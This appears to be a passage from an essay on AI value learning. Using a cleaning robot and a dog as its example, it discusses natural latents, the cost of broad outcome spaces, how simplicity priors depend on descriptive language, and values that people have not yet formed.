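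Wentworth and Lorell give an example in which a variable satisfies one condition but not the other. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000. The bias satisfies mediation, because the flips are independent once we know it. But it fails redundancy, because 1,000 flips give only an estimate of the bias, typically off by about 0.016 if the coin is nearly fair. The side that comes up more often is almost redundant. If all biases are equally likely, the two batches agree about it roughly 98% of the time. But it fails mediation, because that side alone doesn't explain why both batches contain, say, about 900 heads.

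A casino owner might care whether the coin's bias is 0.50 or 0.51. One batch of flips is not enough to tell the two apart, so the theorem does not guarantee that translation will preserve what the owner cares about.

U\* can be expressed in terms of natural latents only if any two worlds that agree on all of them are equally good. Human value itself would not need to be a natural latent, because U\* could be any function of several natural latents, however complicated. But everything people care about would have to leave at least two traces, each sufficient to identify it, and nothing else could link those traces.

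Some of the things people value probably come close. A lasting injury, for example, affects how the dog sounds both morning and evening. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word. They also cite evidence that separately trained neural networks develop similar internal representations. Both points are evidence about common concepts, but people also care about things that leave few traces. If the vacuum cleaner terrifies the dog for a minute while nobody is home, and only one microphone picks up the whimper, there may never be a second trace, but the owner could still care that it happened.

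### What breadth costs

If a designer did find a domain that included everything, the learner would have to choose among far more objectives. Ten yes-or-no variables describe 2¹⁰ = 1,024 worlds. Even if an objective only sorts worlds into good and bad, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible objectives, a number with 309 digits. Each choice between two options gives the learner at most one bit of information, so it would need at least 1,024 choices to identify an arbitrary objective. With thirty variables, it would need more than a billion choices, which would take 34 years at one per second.

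If the learner treated all these objectives as equally likely, it could not shorten this by generalising. Suppose the robot has learned whether the owner considers each of the first 1,023 worlds good or bad. Two objectives still fit, one in which the last world is good and one in which it is bad, and they are equally likely. Marklund and colleagues' information bound depends on a similar lack of connection between outcomes.

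To learn faster, the robot needs a prior that favours some objectives over others. If it assumes that the owner cares about at most one of the ten variables, only 22 objectives remain: two for each variable, plus one under which every world is good and one under which every world is bad. Five well-chosen questions are enough to find the right one. If she may care about up to two variables, there are 472 objectives, and the robot needs at least nine answers.

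Which objectives count as simple depends on the language the designers use to describe the world. Suppose one robot describes the house with the variables "the floor is clean" and "the dog is well". A second robot uses "the floor is clean" and "the house is in balance", where balance means that the floor is clean and the dog is well, or the floor is dirty and the dog is hurt. Both languages describe the same four worlds, and the robots can express the same objectives.

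The owner now tells both robots that a clean floor with a healthy dog is good and a clean floor with a hurt dog is bad. Each robot looks for an objective that depends on a single variable:

| | First robot | Second robot |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest objective that fits | The dog is well | The house is in balance |
| Dirty floor, dog well | Good | Bad |
| Dirty floor, dog hurt | Bad | Good |

The robots have the same evidence and neither prior excludes anything, but they reach opposite conclusions about dirty floors. To most people, "balance" sounds like an artificial variable and "the dog is well" sounds like a natural one. A designer who relies on simplicity is therefore relying on a language that already divides the world roughly as people do.

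More evidence can correct a poor choice of language if the prior gives every objective some probability. Suppose each extra bit in an objective's description halves its prior probability, and each of the owner's requests is nine times as likely under U\* as under its main rival. If the robot's language makes the description of U\* 100 bits longer than the rival's, U\* becomes more probable than the rival after 32 requests. If the difference is 1,000 bits, it takes 316 requests. If the domain omits the dog, no number of requests would make up for the omission.

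This is an advantage of a broad domain, but it has limits. The robot may keep cleaning fast until U\* becomes the most probable objective. Evidence can also be much harder to obtain than in this example. Kosoy and Appel describe a game in which an agent earns a reward only by entering the right password. A six-digit password contains about 20 bits, but an agent that has to guess needs half a million attempts on average. A robot whose owner only ever said "not that" would be in a similar position.

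### Values that people have not formed yet

A broad domain can contain U\* only if U\* exists. The owner may never have considered whether frightening the dog is a kind of harm. If she has no view about that, her wishes don't yet determine a utility for worlds in which the robot frightens the dog.

London and Mohseni use Jeffrey-Bolker theory to model how people refine their values by drawing new distinctions. In their main example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange and see only two options, sharing it or fighting over it. Each thinks any gain for one is a loss for the other. On reflection, they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so one way of sharing gives both what they want. The option "share the orange" contained better and worse versions that neither had distinguished.

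Distinguishing between versions of an option is useful because it lets a person choose the best one instead of accepting a mixture. Suppose the owner can tell the robot either to clean the floor or to leave it alone, which is worth 0.6 to her. If told to clean, the robot has a 60% chance of cleaning carefully, worth 0.96, and a 40% chance of cleaning fast, worth 0.19. "Clean the floor" is then worth 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.19 = 0.652, slightly more than leaving it alone. Once she distinguishes the two ways of cleaning, she can ask for careful cleaning and get 0.96.

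London and Mohseni prove a general version of this. They assume that an option's present value to a person equals the value she expects to give it, on average, after thinking it through, and that she is unsure how its parts will compare. If reflection has no drawbacks, she can then expect to gain by splitting her best option. If it does have drawbacks, she should continue only while the expected gain outweighs them. They also let her keep a catch-all option for actions she hasn't thought of, and treat discovering a new action as splitting the catch-all.

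A value learner may therefore be unable to answer its question from a person's past choices. If the owner chose "clean the floor" before she had considered how the robot cleans, her choice shows only that she valued the mixture at more than 0.6. Asking her for details may change her values as well as reveal them. If the robot asks whether she minds the dog being frightened, she may form an opinion she didn't have before, and she might have formed a different one if it had asked whether the dog soon recovers.

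Some philosophers of mind go further and treat the way people divide up possibilities as part of what they value. Suppose the owner's dog has died and she sincerely says that she no longer cares which products the robot uses. When she plans the cleaning, though, she still sorts the products into those safe for dogs and those that aren't, and this affects what she buys. We could call this an outdated habit that she ought to drop, or we could call her ambivalent and say she might reasonably resolve the conflict by changing either her categories or her stated wishes.

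If her categories do hold some of her values, a utility function on Ω leaves something out even if it assigns the right number to every world, because it doesn't record which distinctions she plans with. A robot that translated her wishes into a finer ontology would discard her categories. This argument applies to people, who have limited time and memory, but not to an ideal agent in Jeffrey-Bolker theory, which calculates the same desirability for a plan however it divides up the possibilities.

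The best reply is that a fixed target can exist even if nobody has reached it. London and Mohseni compare their ordinary agents with an unbounded agent who has considered every distinction and settled the value of every option. An ordinary agent's utilities are the same as the unbounded agent's, but restricted to the distinctions the ordinary agent has drawn so far. U\* could then be the utility function the owner would have after unlimited reflection.

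But London and Mohseni assume this endpoint as an idealisation and don't argue that real people have one. The owner's values might settle differently depending on which distinctions she considers first or whose advice she takes. There would then be several candidates for U\*. If they differed on how much a brief fright matters, for instance, the robot would have no correct answer to discover. It could still leave such questions to her and learn whatever the candidates have in common. If they all rank a healthy dog above a hurt one, the robot can learn that ranking, but only if its outcome space includes the dog.
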